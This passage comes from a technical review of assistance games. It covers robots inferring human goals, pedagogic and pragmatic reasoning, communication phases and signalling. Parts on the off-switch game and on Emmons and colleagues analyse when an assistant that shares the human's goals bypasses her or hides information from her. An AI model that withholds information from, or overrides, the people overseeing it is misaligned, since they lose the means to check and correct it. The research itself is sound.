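In the experiment, the planning robot was safer but slower. After excluding two participants who had not followed instructions, Pellegrinelli and colleagues saw no collisions in its 26 trials, compared with collisions in 8 trials for predict-then-act and 12 for the fixed order. Their automatic measure, which covered fewer people because of tracking errors, found that people's hands were within 8 centimetres of the robot's 0.44% of the time with predict-then-act and never with planning. The planning robot took 64.6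 seconds on average to stamp the boxes, compared with 56.7 for predict-then-act and 46.4 for the fixed order.

People spent less time idle with the planning robot (0.46 seconds) than with the fixed-order one (1.62 seconds). According to the abstract, they also spent less time idle than with the predict-then-act robot, but the reported tests don't show this difference. Participants' ratings did not depend on the method, but they were lower after a collision.

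It is unclear how much of the improvement in safety came from planning over several goals, because the planning robot also kept watching the person throughout, while the predict-then-act robot stopped once it had chosen a box. A robot that predicted one goal but kept checking its prediction might have avoided many of the same collisions.

The planning method is poorly suited to deciding when to ask, because it keeps the calculation manageable by assuming at every moment that the robot will know the person's goal a moment later. This was reasonable with the gift boxes, where the robot could only watch. In an assistance game, a robot that made the same assumption would never give up anything to ask a question, because it would always expect to learn the answer on the next turn without asking. It would act first even if asking was clearly better.

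All these methods need a list of possible goals. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that when there are too many goals, or nobody can list them, an assistant should instead increase the person's ability to control their environment. Clearing a blocked doorway, for example, helps someone reach whatever is on the other side. The assistant then doesn't need to infer a goal, but it can't favour likely goals over unlikely ones.

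### When the human does not yet know what she wants

If the human doesn't know θ, she may not be able to answer a question usefully until she has tried some of the options, even if asking carries no penalty. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the first author's retrospective on the assistive bandits work, gives the example of someone who has never eaten durian and may not be able to say whether she wants it for dinner.

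In the game of Chan and colleagues, there are *N* options with unknown average rewards. Every round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an option, based on the rewards she has had so far.
2. The robot hears her suggestion and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which option the robot chose and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

Chan and colleagues prove that for the robot to choose a worse option with probability at most *f*, her suggestions so far must contain at least (1 − *f*) log₂ *N* − 1 bits of information about which option is best. With 16 dishes, each equally likely to be her favourite, and *f* = 0.1, that is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. Her suggestions can't contain more information about her favourite than her experience does. If all she learns from a meal is whether she liked it, each meal provides at most one bit, so she must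 eat at least three meals, and in practice probably many more, before the robot can be that accurate.

It is much easier to help someone who already knows what she likes and only sometimes picks the wrong thing. A robot that always chooses her most frequent suggestion then makes a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose she enjoys her usual dish half the time and would enjoy a new one 80% of the time. She tries the new dish once, happens not to enjoy it, and goes back to suggesting the usual one because it has the better record. The robot takes this as a settled preference and serves the usual dish from then on, so neither of them finds out that the new dish is better.

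Chan and colleagues show how a robot can avoid this if the human most often suggests the dish with the best average so far. The robot has to keep serving every dish, at longer and longer intervals, even when she suggests something else, so that she gradually learns how good each one is. In the other rounds, it serves her most frequent suggestion. Her suggestions improve, and the average loss per round falls to zero.

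Suggestions that reveal what she has just experienced can also help. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and she suggests the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. On her own, she would keep returning to bad options. But the robot can infer every reward from her next suggestion, so in theory the pair can do as well as the best learner who sees the rewards directly. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a trained robot helping this human earned 3.5 units less reward than it would have by always using the best option. The best learner without a robot earned 3.2 units less.

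Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot moves first each round and either chooses an option itself or lets the human choose. It can learn from her only on the rounds when she chooses. The trained robot first tried the options evenly so that she could learn about them, then let her choose while it watched, and finally used the option it thought was best. The game therefore had something like a communication phase, but only after a phase of action. A robot trained to help a human who already knew the rewards skipped the initial phase of action.

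These experiments used simple programs in place of humans, and the robot's help depended on a suitable model of them. One program chose the option with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise picked at random. A robot trained with that program raised total reward by 2.13 over 50 rounds, but a robot trained to expect someone who already knew what they liked lowered it by 3.95. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study how people actually learn what they like.

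Few researchers seem to have pursued this within the theory of assistance. According to the retrospective, hardly anyone in AI safety built on the model, mainly because assistance games were too hard to apply to large systems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* still assumes that the human knows from the start of each round what the assistant needs to find out.

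## Can physical actions replace a communication phase?

A human may know exactly what she wants but have no way to tell the robot. If they can only work on the task, the robot has to learn her goal from how she works.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she does nothing. A robot that assumes she acts as though it already knew her goal doesn't work out that she wants soup, and the meal fails. Given the same moves, a robot that expects her to correct its mistakes reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so she must want soup.

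A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly for what the robot will infer from them, and a pragmatic robot assumes that she does. A literal human acts as though the robot had nothing to learn from her, and a literal robot assumes that she acts this way. The instructive demonstrator in the apprenticeship game was also pedagogic, but she had a separate teaching phase.

### How one round of reasoning removes an ambiguity

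In the block game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human and then the robot each add one block. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1. If a literal robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2, seeing the human place a block at the side raises that probability only to 1/3.

The human can't get past this limit by choosing more carefully. Let *b* be the robot's starting belief in her true goal, *k* the number of moves that would be best for that goal if she worked alone, and *m* the number that would be best for the only other goal. If all *k* moves are also among the *m*, one move can raise the robot's belief to at most

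*mb* / (*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)).

With *k* = 1 and *m* = 2, this is below one half whenever *b* is below 1/3.

A pedagogic human gets around the limit by working out how a literal robot would respond to each of her moves. She assumes that this robot sometimes makes mistakes. The usual model of such a chooser is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × value). At *β* = 0 the choice is random, and a higher *β* means that the chooser picks the best action more reliably. If the literal robot has a *β* of 1, it puts its own block at the side 34% of the time after she uses the side, and 88% of the time after she uses the top. She can then compare her moves:

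| Her goal | Best move if alone | Expected score from side | Expected score from top | Best move with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Side | 0.68 | −0.24 | Side |
| B | Side or top | 1.32 | 1.76 | Top |

If she wants B, placing her block on top is now strictly better, because the robot is then more likely to place its own block correctly. She therefore places her block on the side only if she wants A. A pragmatic robot repeats her calculation, so when it sees her block on the side, it concludes that she wants A.

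The method depends on the mistakes she expects from the literal robot. If the robot never made mistakes, it would answer a side block with a top block and a top block with a side block. She would score 0 if she wanted A and 2 if she wanted B, whichever move she made, so the ambiguity would remain. If the robot made very few mistakes, as at *β* = 10, she would expect 2.000 from a top block and 1.997 from a side block when she wanted B. A perfect maximiser would act on that difference, but a real person might not.

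How much the pragmatic robot learns also depends on the human's own reliability. With the scores in the table, a side block should raise the robot's belief in A from 0.2 to 0.95 if her *β* is 10 and to 0.71 if it is 5. If her *β* is 1, the belief should rise only to 0.31, which is no better than the literal robot's limit.

### Planning for a human who teaches

In longer tasks, the same circular problem arises on every turn. The meaning of the human's action depends on what she would have done with a different goal, which depends on how she expects the robot to interpret her. Malik and colleagues' method handles this without searching through all her possible decision rules.

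It works backwards from the last turn, building up plans for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action *a*ᴿ to take now and a further plan *v*(*a*ᴴ) for each action the human might take. For instance, the robot might make meat now, then bread if she makes bread, or tomatoes if she makes tomatoes. By the time the method evaluates σ, it has already calculated what each further plan is worth in every state and for every recipe. It can therefore compare the human's actions directly:

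α_σ(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ · max over *a*ᴴ of Σ *T*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ, *s*′) · α_{*v*(*a*ᴴ)}(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. Here a state includes the recipe as well as the food on the counter, and α_σ(*s*) is the expected reward from following σ in state *s*. This is the generalised Bellman update.

The human knows the recipe and sees everything else, so the method can pick her best action separately for each state. If something were hidden from her, her best action would also depend on her beliefs about it. If the human makes mistakes, the method averages over her likely actions instead of taking the maximum.

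The new method is much faster than the standard exact method, even in very small kitchen games. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish in two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

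Malik and colleagues also adapted an approximate method that estimates values by simulating many possible games. In a kitchen with four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted method reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified version, but results varied a lot between runs. The update removes one source of exponential growth, but planning under uncertainty is still hard in general, and these kitchens are far simpler than a real one.

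In the sandwich-or-soup kitchen, the best pair of policies uses inaction as a signal. The robot starts with meat. The human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. They can still finish the sandwich because it takes three units of ingredients and two cooks can prepare four in two turns, though doing nothing would be a poor move for a cook working alone.

Fisac and colleagues calculated how often teaching of this kind would succeed in a kitchen with four recipes:

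| Human's reliability (*β*) | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

A human who never makes mistakes can therefore do without a communication phase in this kitchen, and a human with a *β* of 5 can nearly do without one. At a *β* of 1, her actions are so erratic that teaching barely helps.

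### When one move is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* simplifies planning further by assuming that the robot, though uncertain about the goal on the present turn, will know it from the next turn on. The later turns are then an ordinary planning problem for each goal, with the human and robot acting as a single team, and only the present turn requires reasoning about beliefs.

On that turn, the method considers four players in succession:

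1. A literal human chooses the best move for each goal as if she were alone.
2. A literal robot infers her goal on that assumption and picks a reply, with some chance of error.
3. A pedagogic human chooses the best move for each goal given that robot's likely reply.
4. A pragmatic robot infers the goal from the pedagogic human's choices and picks the best reply.

The robot that planned around the gift boxes also assumed that it would know the person's goal a moment later. That assumption is usually too optimistic, but the human's first move can make it true in what *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls action-separable games. In these games, every goal has best first moves that are not best for any other goal, so the human can reveal the goal without giving anything up. The approximation is then exact for perfectly rational players, and there is no need to consider players beyond the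 fourth.

The procedure checks both conditions before it returns an answer. It first solves the task for each known goal, then examines every combination of a goal, a human action and a robot action. With four goals and four actions per agent, there are 64 combinations, while the coordinator in the standard reduction would have 1,024 options on every turn.

The first condition limits how many goals the human can signal. Four actions can distinguish at most four goals. In a kitchen with four actions and eight recipes, some recipes would have to share a first action, so the robot would learn only which group contains the human's recipe. Even when there are enough actions, the reasoning may not assign a different one to each goal. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that methods like that of Fisac and colleagues choose the best action for each goal separately,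 so two goals can end up with the same action. Carrying the reasoning to its limit tends to give each goal its own action.

The second condition fails when the human has to sacrifice something to teach the robot. In the paperclip game, the human with a mild preference for staples gave up 0.02 of her own output to make one of each. She has to weigh that loss against what the robot will do with the information, and the one-round theorem no longer guarantees that the resulting pair of policies is optimal.

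If either condition fails, the procedure reports that the game is not action-separable and returns no policy. A designer could still use the approximation, but, like the gift-box robot's planning method, it would undervalue later communication. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* leaves a multi-turn version to future work.

Its tests are also limited to the block game. They compare the beliefs of a literal and a pragmatic robot for many combinations of starting belief and reliability. If both robots start with a belief of 0.01 in shape A, a side block can raise the literal robot's belief only to about 0.02, while the pragmatic robot's belief approaches 1 if the human is reliable enough. These are calculations with model humans, so they confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about whether people would choose their blocks this way.

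### If the human is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a literal human's actions. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare this mistake with the opposite one, in which a literal robot works with a pedagogic human. The block game allows both. If shape B is the goal 80% of the time and everyone follows their policy perfectly, the players build the right shape with these probabilities:

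| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The pragmatic robot fails when a literal human wants B and happens to start at the side, because it takes her block as a sign that she wants A.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal human. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so switching to a pragmatic robot can't increase the reward. Switching instead to a pedagogic human can't reduce it, because a pedagogic human by definition does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.

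The theorem compares two mistakes, and a designer also needs to know how often each would occur. In the block game, the literal robot succeeds 80% of the time whether or not the human teaches. If a proportion *q* of humans teach, the pragmatic robot succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4*q*, so it is the better choice when more than half of humans teach.

Milli and Dragan found less reason to expect an advantage from pragmatic inference when they tested it on human data. The data came from an earlier experiment in which sixty people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or lose points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that its score would add to their bonus. Milli and Dragan measured how often each robot identified the safe colours. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse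 with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, but the difference was not significant.

People may vary in how much they teach, which would hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. But letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help. A model that predicts people's actions more accurately doesn't necessarily lead to better inferences about their goals.

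Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with twelve people, and the results were more favourable to pragmatic robots. Each person cooked with a pragmatic and a literal virtual robot, with two turns to complete a recipe. Overall, the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was clearly better when there were five possible recipes and about the same as the literal robot when there were two, three or four. Ten participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

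Many participants described behaving similarly with both robots, and one said she tried to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people may teach even a robot that doesn't expect to be taught. However, the experimenters had told participants which robot expected teaching, and ten participants had technical backgrounds. The study is also much smaller than the one Milli and Dragan used, and its tasks were short enough to make teaching easy.

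*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends pragmatic robots for a different reason, arguing that they give the human more control even when their model of her is wrong. In the block game, the pragmatic robot always puts its own block at the side, so her block alone determines the shape. A human who wants A can always get it, whereas a literal robot that starts out confident of B will build B whatever she does. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's theorem because a human who doesn't know how the pragmatic robot interprets her moves may still choose the wrong move, even though every goal is achievable.

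### What the assistant's actions can show or hide

An assistant's physical actions can also inform the human. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a remote computer that keeps no log by default. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment earns −0.5 on average, so she does better by doing nothing, which earns 0. With a log, she can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, which earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns on logging before it installs the software, which lets the human see when the installation has failed.

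In other cases the optimal assistant hides information from the human. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have given the human a more informative observation, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons for an assistant that shares the human's goals to take such an action.

The first reason for an assistant to interfere with what the human observes is to convey information of its own, as the assistant did when it removed incompatible versions from the software list. Each removal hides the fact that a version is available, but a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the remaining versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary if one judges the information provided by the policy as a whole. Letting the human communicate their preferences would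 not stop the assistant from shortening the list, because the human lacks information about the software. The assistant needs its own channel to tell the human which versions are compatible.

Another reason is to find out what the human wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job, both with ordinary processors but of different brands. She cares a little about the brand, and a lot about whether a computer specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for her. A good choice is worth 1 in her decision and 10 in the assistant's, and a bad choice is worth 0 in either.

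If she picks the brand she likes, the assistant learns nothing about the more important preference. The assistant can, in effect, ask her about it by making one of the computers look like a graphics computer and seeing which she picks. With even odds on each preference, this loses 0.5 on average, because she can no longer choose by brand, but it raises the later choice's expected reward from 5 to 10.

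A direct channel for preferences removes this incentive. The human can say which kind of computer she prefers and still choose her favourite brand, for a total of 11 instead of 10.5. A channel that only lets the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the human is the one with something to report. Even without a channel, she could agree with the assistant that choosing the first computer means "graphics" and choosing the second means "ordinary". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to ignore which of those two computers she prefers.

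Their theorem assumes that using the channel does not reduce the payoff. If answering a question lowered her payoff by more than 0.5, the assistant in this example would do better to disguise the computer than to ask. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions for a person that asking every time would be cumbersome.

The last reason is that the human makes mistakes. In their example, she must choose between two settings for a command, one of which is better by either 7 or 1 with equal odds. The assistant can show her a manual that gives the exact difference or a summary that identifies only the better setting. If she chooses by the Boltzmann model with a *β* of 1, she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual makes her slightly more accurate when the difference is 7, but when it is 1, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time.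 With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and picks the worse setting only 2% of the time.

Letting her communicate her preferences can't remove this incentive, because the assistant already knows them. But the result depends on the Boltzmann model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Someone who read the manual and always picked the better setting would not need the summary.

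Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one attribute she could see and one she couldn't. The assistant knew the hidden attribute of two products and could remove products from her view. When she chose reliably, removing too many products wasted her knowledge of their visible attributes. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by leaving only one product in view.

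## How do the players know that a communication phase has begun or ended?

In the block game, the human doesn't have to announce that her first block is a message, because the robot treats every block as evidence of what she wants. When some actions count as messages and others don't, the players also need to know which are which. For example, if a person spells out a number by moving left and right through a practice maze, the robot has to know where the number starts and ends.

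In the apprenticeship game, the learning phase ends at a fixed time. The lunch robot in the noisy kitchen instead stops asking questions when its belief crosses a threshold. The human can't predict when the robot will stop, because she doesn't know what it has misheard. This does no harm if she only has to answer questions, but it would matter if her next action meant one thing during the conversation and another afterwards.

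### A message slot in every turn

A decentralised POMDP extends the POMDP to a team whose members each see a different part of the world and choose their own actions. Researchers add communication by reserving part of every turn for messages. Pynadath and Tambe's model puts this part just before each action, while *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* puts it at the end of the turn. Both models fix when a message can arrive, so the players can't mistake a message for a task action.

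A fixed slot also makes silence informative. Suppose the human wants soup with probability 0.7 and a sandwich with probability 0.3, and each message lowers the reward by 1. If she names the dish every time, she loses 1. If she speaks only when she wants a sandwich, she loses 0.3 on average. The robot still always learns which dish she wants, because it can infer that she wants soup once the slot has passed without a message.

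This works less well if messages can get lost. If one in ten is lost, silence raises the probability the robot assigns to soup only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 0.96. If she had promised to name the dish either way, the robot would notice a missing message and could wait for her to repeat it on the next turn.

The rules don't mark the end of a communication phase, because the communication slot returns on every turn. The phase ends when nobody will send anything more. In a standard assistance game, both players can work out when that is, since they both know the policies and can compute the robot's belief. In a team whose members keep making private observations, an agent can't tell whether a teammate is about to see something worth reporting, so it has to keep listening.

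### One round of messages before play

A designer can make the end of the conversation unmistakable by allowing only one round. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* does this in a version of its game that adds free messages:

1. The human and the assistant each make a private observation.
2. Each sends one message from a fixed list, both at the same time.
3. The assistant goes ahead with a proposed action, shuts itself off or waits for the human.
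4. If it waits, she either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

The players send their messages simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other's message. The assistant can't ask a question in this round and get the answer before it acts.

The game's basic example, which has no messages, concerns a human who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0. Running it is worth:

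| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by approving the code only when her computer runs 2.0, for an average of 1. The players do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for 2.0. Running code for 1.0 on the wrong computer loses only 1, and by waiting the assistant reveals that it has code for 2.0. So the players can communicate at step 3 whether or not the rules include a message round.

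A free message with two possible values raises the average to 2, regardless of which player sends it. If the assistant can report which code it has, it can always leave the decision to the human, and if the human can report her version instead, the assistant can always decide alone. In general, a player who can communicate everything it observes can leave the whole decision to the other without loss.

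### How a narrow channel can reduce deference

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives an example intended to show that an assistant that can tell the human more can leave fewer decisions to her. The assistant sees A1 or A2 with probability *p* each, and A3 otherwise. The human sees B1, B2, B3 or B4, each equally likely. Only the assistant can send messages.

The table shows the value of the proposed action multiplied by the probability of what the assistant sees. The average payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

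| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the assistant should always wait. The human then approves only in B4, for an average of 30/4 = 7.5. If the assistant instead acted alone in A3, the average would be 7.25.

With two possible messages, the assistant can send one in A1 and the other in A2, and act alone in A3. The human approves in B1 and B4 after the first message and in B2 and B4 after the second. The average rises to (15 + 15 + 9)/4 = 9.75. Acting alone in A3 earns 9, where a fully informed human would have earned 11, but both messages can then be used to separate A1 from A2, where a mistake loses more. The assistant now waits with probability 2*p*, so if *p* is 0.05, adding the second message takes it from always waiting to waiting 10% of the time. With a third message, it can report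 everything it sees, and it always waits again.

With the printed payoffs, however, the assistant can also earn 9.75 while always waiting, by using one message for A1 and the other for both A2 and A3, so an optimal assistant doesn't have to wait less often. Raising the payoff in the cell for A3 and B3 from 1 to 1.5 fixes the example. With two messages, acting alone in A3 then earns 9.875, while always waiting still earns 9.75. With no messages, always waiting is still best.

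Giving the human a channel can have the opposite effect. In another of the paper's examples, letting her send one bit raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.3, and the optimal assistant waits 40% of the time instead of 20%. A designer therefore can't assume that widening or narrowing a channel will change deference in a particular direction.

According to the paper, who decides can matter even though widening the channel never lowers the shared payoff. A payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about, so an assistant that bypasses her more often could do harm that the payoff doesn't include. The paper's results cover a single decision by a rational human whose feedback is free, and they don't establish how often such cases arise in practice.

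### A conversation that contains its own ending

A single round of communication can be too short or too long, depending on what the players have seen. In the communication games of *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, the length of the conversation can depend on its content. Alice and Bob have private information and exchange bits by following a tree. Each branching point specifies who speaks and which observations lead that player to send a 0 or a 1, and the bit determines which branch they follow. The conversation ends when they reach the end of a branch, which specifies the action taken by Charlie, who has no private information.

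Suppose Alice knows whether a guest wants soup or a sandwich, and Bob knows whether the white or the brown bread is fresh. Alice speaks first. If she sends 0, for soup, the conversation is over and Charlie makes soup. If she sends 1, Bob sends a bit to say which bread to use. All three players hear every bit, so they always know whose turn it is and whether anyone has more to say, without needing a separate signal for "finished".

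The length of a tree is the number of bits on its longest branch, which is two here. Good short trees can be hard to find. Even if Alice sends only one bit, with 20 possible observations there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose the observations for which she sends a 1.

The paper proves that a computer can find a good tree quickly if it may use more bits than necessary. Let *C* be the length of the shortest tree that earns an average reward of α, and let *m* be the number of actions. For any δ above zero, the algorithm finds a tree that earns at least α − δ, with a length at most proportional to

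2ᶜ · min(*m*, 2ᶜ) / δ².

The computing time is polynomial in the number of observations, the number of actions and 1/δ. The bound on the length doesn't depend on the number of observations.

The algorithm first builds a simplified game. It chooses a limited number of overlapping sets of observations for each player, and treats two observations as the same if they belong to exactly the same sets. It picks the sets so that the best short tree earns almost as much in the simplified game as in the original. Alice and Bob then each send one bit per set to say whether their observation belongs to it, and Charlie takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because the number of sets is fixed, the players know before they start how long this conversation will be.

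Some of the extra length is unavoidable. The paper proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a perfect tree with fewer than 2^(*C* − 2) bits, where *C* is the number of bits in the shortest perfect tree. If *C* is ten, the bound is 256 bits.

The guarantee is of little use for games of ordinary size. With *C* = 3, four actions and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 3,200 bits before any constant factor. If Alice and Bob each had a million possible observations, they could report everything they saw in a total of 40 bits. The algorithm may need far fewer bits than its bound allows, but the theorem guarantees a shorter conversation than full disclosure only if the number of possible observations is enormous.

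In a standard assistance game, Bob would have nothing to report and the robot would take the action itself. If an informed player acts in Charlie's place, the shortest tree never gets longer, and it gets shorter by at most log₂ *m* bits, rounded up.

### Stopping when the players agree

Players without a tree could take turns naming the action they currently think is best, and stop when they name the same one. This natural stopping rule can end the conversation too soon.

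Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different coin toss. They can bet that the coins match or that they differ, which earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or they can take a safe 0.6. Each sees only one coin and puts the chance of a match at ½, so both recommend the safe option and they stop talking. If they had told each other what they saw, which takes two bits in total, they would have earned 1. Repeating their recommendations wouldn't help, because each would recommend the safe option whichever way their coin had landed.

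*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* shows that, if *C* is now the length of the shortest perfect tree, the players in some games agree immediately and earn only 2^(−*C*/2). With *C* = 10, that is 1/32, on a scale where no reward exceeds 1. The players can instead stop only when further rounds would never change the action they agree on. This guarantees at least 2^(−*C*/2), but in some games the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible observations, even though an agent with 1,000 possible observations could report what it saw in ten bits.

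### A signal that opens each phase

In the models so far, the rules provide a separate time for messages. The repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* has no such time. Each round goes as follows:

1. The human sees her preference for the round and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not her preference, and takes an action of its own.
3. Both collect the same reward, which depends on the two actions and the preference.

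The assistant's policy is a list with one reply for each human action. In ordinary rounds, the human chooses the action that gets the reply that suits her current preference. Occasionally her algorithm, which learns from past preferences, finds that a different list would work better. She then needs to send the new list to the assistant, and she can only do so through these same actions.

One of the paper's methods solves this with a signal. Take a game with four human actions, 16 assistant actions and 65,536 rounds. Before play starts, the two players agree on a code for lists of replies and draw a random string of 16 human actions, which they both remember. A communication phase then has these steps:

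1. The human plays the 16 actions of the string, whatever her preferences are in those rounds.
2. The assistant, which compares her latest 16 actions with the string after every round, recognises it.
3. She plays eight more actions, which spell out the new list. It has four replies, and two actions are enough to specify each, since 4² = 16.
4. The assistant adopts the new list, and ordinary play resumes.

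Only the start of the phase needs a signal. The code always has eight actions, so both players can find the end by counting actions. In general, with *M* human actions, *K* assistant actions and *T* rounds, the string has 2 log_*M* *T* actions, rounded up, and the code has *M* log_*M* *K* actions.

Each phase therefore takes 24 rounds, in which the players might earn nothing. If the human changes the list 100 times, the phases take up 2,400 rounds, or about 3.7% of the game. If she changed it every 24 rounds, communication would take up the whole game. The scheme works only because her algorithm rarely changes policies.

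### The chance of a false alarm

The human might happen to play the string's 16 actions during ordinary play. The assistant would then read her next eight actions as a code and adopt a list she didn't mean to send.

The chance that a given run of 16 ordinary actions matches the string is 4⁻¹⁶, or about one in 4.3 billion. The game contains fewer than 65,536 such runs, so the chance that any of them matches is at most 65,536/4¹⁶, or 1/65,536. Even if a false alarm ruined the entire game, it would reduce the reward by at most 65,536 units, so false alarms lower the expected total by at most 1.

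This calculation requires the string to be random and independent of the human's ordinary play. If the signal were 16 repetitions of one action, a human whose preference stayed the same for 16 rounds could easily set it off. The paper assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the players draw the string. The human's choice of policy depends only on past preferences and her algorithm's own random numbers, so her ordinary actions can't depend on the string either.

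That assumption matters for learning as well as for false alarms. If an opponent could choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds, players who make their random choices separately could do badly whatever learning method they used. The paper constructs games with four human actions and at least five preferences in which such players average at least 0.3 less per round than the best fixed pair of policies.

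### Which guarantee depends on the signal

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the signalling scheme is part of Theorem 4.2, whose regret bound grows roughly as *T*^(1/2). The theorem's statement includes only the shared code, and the proof adds the random string. In Theorem 4.1, whose regret bound grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), the players share neither beforehand. Both theorems provide polynomial-time algorithms.

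Under Theorem 4.1, nobody tells the assistant that the human has changed her policy. The assistant runs a separate learning process for each of her four actions to find, by trial and error, which of the 16 replies earns the most reward. When she changes what an action means, the old reply earns less and the assistant gradually moves to another. This game has no communication phase to recognise, but the assistant loses reward while it experiments.

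Neither theorem guarantees anything useful in a game of 65,536 rounds. If every constant factor is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the full bound in Theorem 4.2 is about 1.3 million units of regret and the one in Theorem 4.1 is about 2.6 million, although the players can't lose more than 65,536. The bound in Theorem 4.2 drops below one unit per round only after nearly 200 million rounds. The algorithms may do much better than their bounds, but the paper reports no experiments to test this.

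Signalling also doesn't make the right list easier to find, even if the signal is perfectly understood. With four actions, the human can call for at most four different replies, so her algorithm has to choose the four that together serve her preferences best. This choice contains a well-known hard problem, maximum coverage, which is to pick a limited number of sets that cover as many items as possible. That difficulty is why both theorems compare the players with about 63% of the best fixed pair's reward.

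The scheme is also demanding for the human, who has to remember a random string, recompute the best policy pair as her preferences come in, and give up 24 rounds of useful action each time she changes the list. A program could do this for her, but it would need access to her preference in every round.

The models divide control over the switch as follows:

| Model | What opens communication | What ends it | Who controls the switch |
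|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship game | The start of the game | A fixed time | The designer |
| Lunch robot in the noisy kitchen | The robot's question | The robot's belief crosses a threshold | The robot |
| Decentralised POMDP with communication | A slot in every turn | The end of the slot | The rules fix the slot, and each player decides whether to use it |
| Off-switch game with messages | The private observations | One message from each player | The rules, though the assistant can still signal by waiting |
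| Communication game with a tree | The private observations | The bits reach the end of a branch | Alice and Bob, through the bits they send |
| Talking until agreement | The private observations | Both players name the same action | Both players |
| Repeated game with a shared code | A random string of human actions | The last action of a fixed-length code | The human |
| Repeated game without a code | No separate phase | No separate phase | Nobody; the assistant adapts to the rewards |

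## Does the split appear in trained game-playing agents and in robots working with people?

In the repeated game with a shared code, a designer supplies both the code and the signal that introduces it. Researchers have also trained two programs together on a shared reward, without supplying a code or a signal, to see what communication develops.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two agents on a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds, only one of which is worth collecting. The principal, which stands in for the human, knows which kind it is, but the assistant does not. On each of ten steps, both agents move one square or stay still. Walking onto an object collects it, which earns the pair 1 point if it is the right kind and loses them 1 if it is the wrong kind. The agents can't send messages, and they get no rewards until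 the game is over, so the assistant has to work out the right kind from the principal's movements.

Each agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error which moves lead to more reward. The agents received no separate reward for teaching or watching. Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents and tested them on 100 new layouts.

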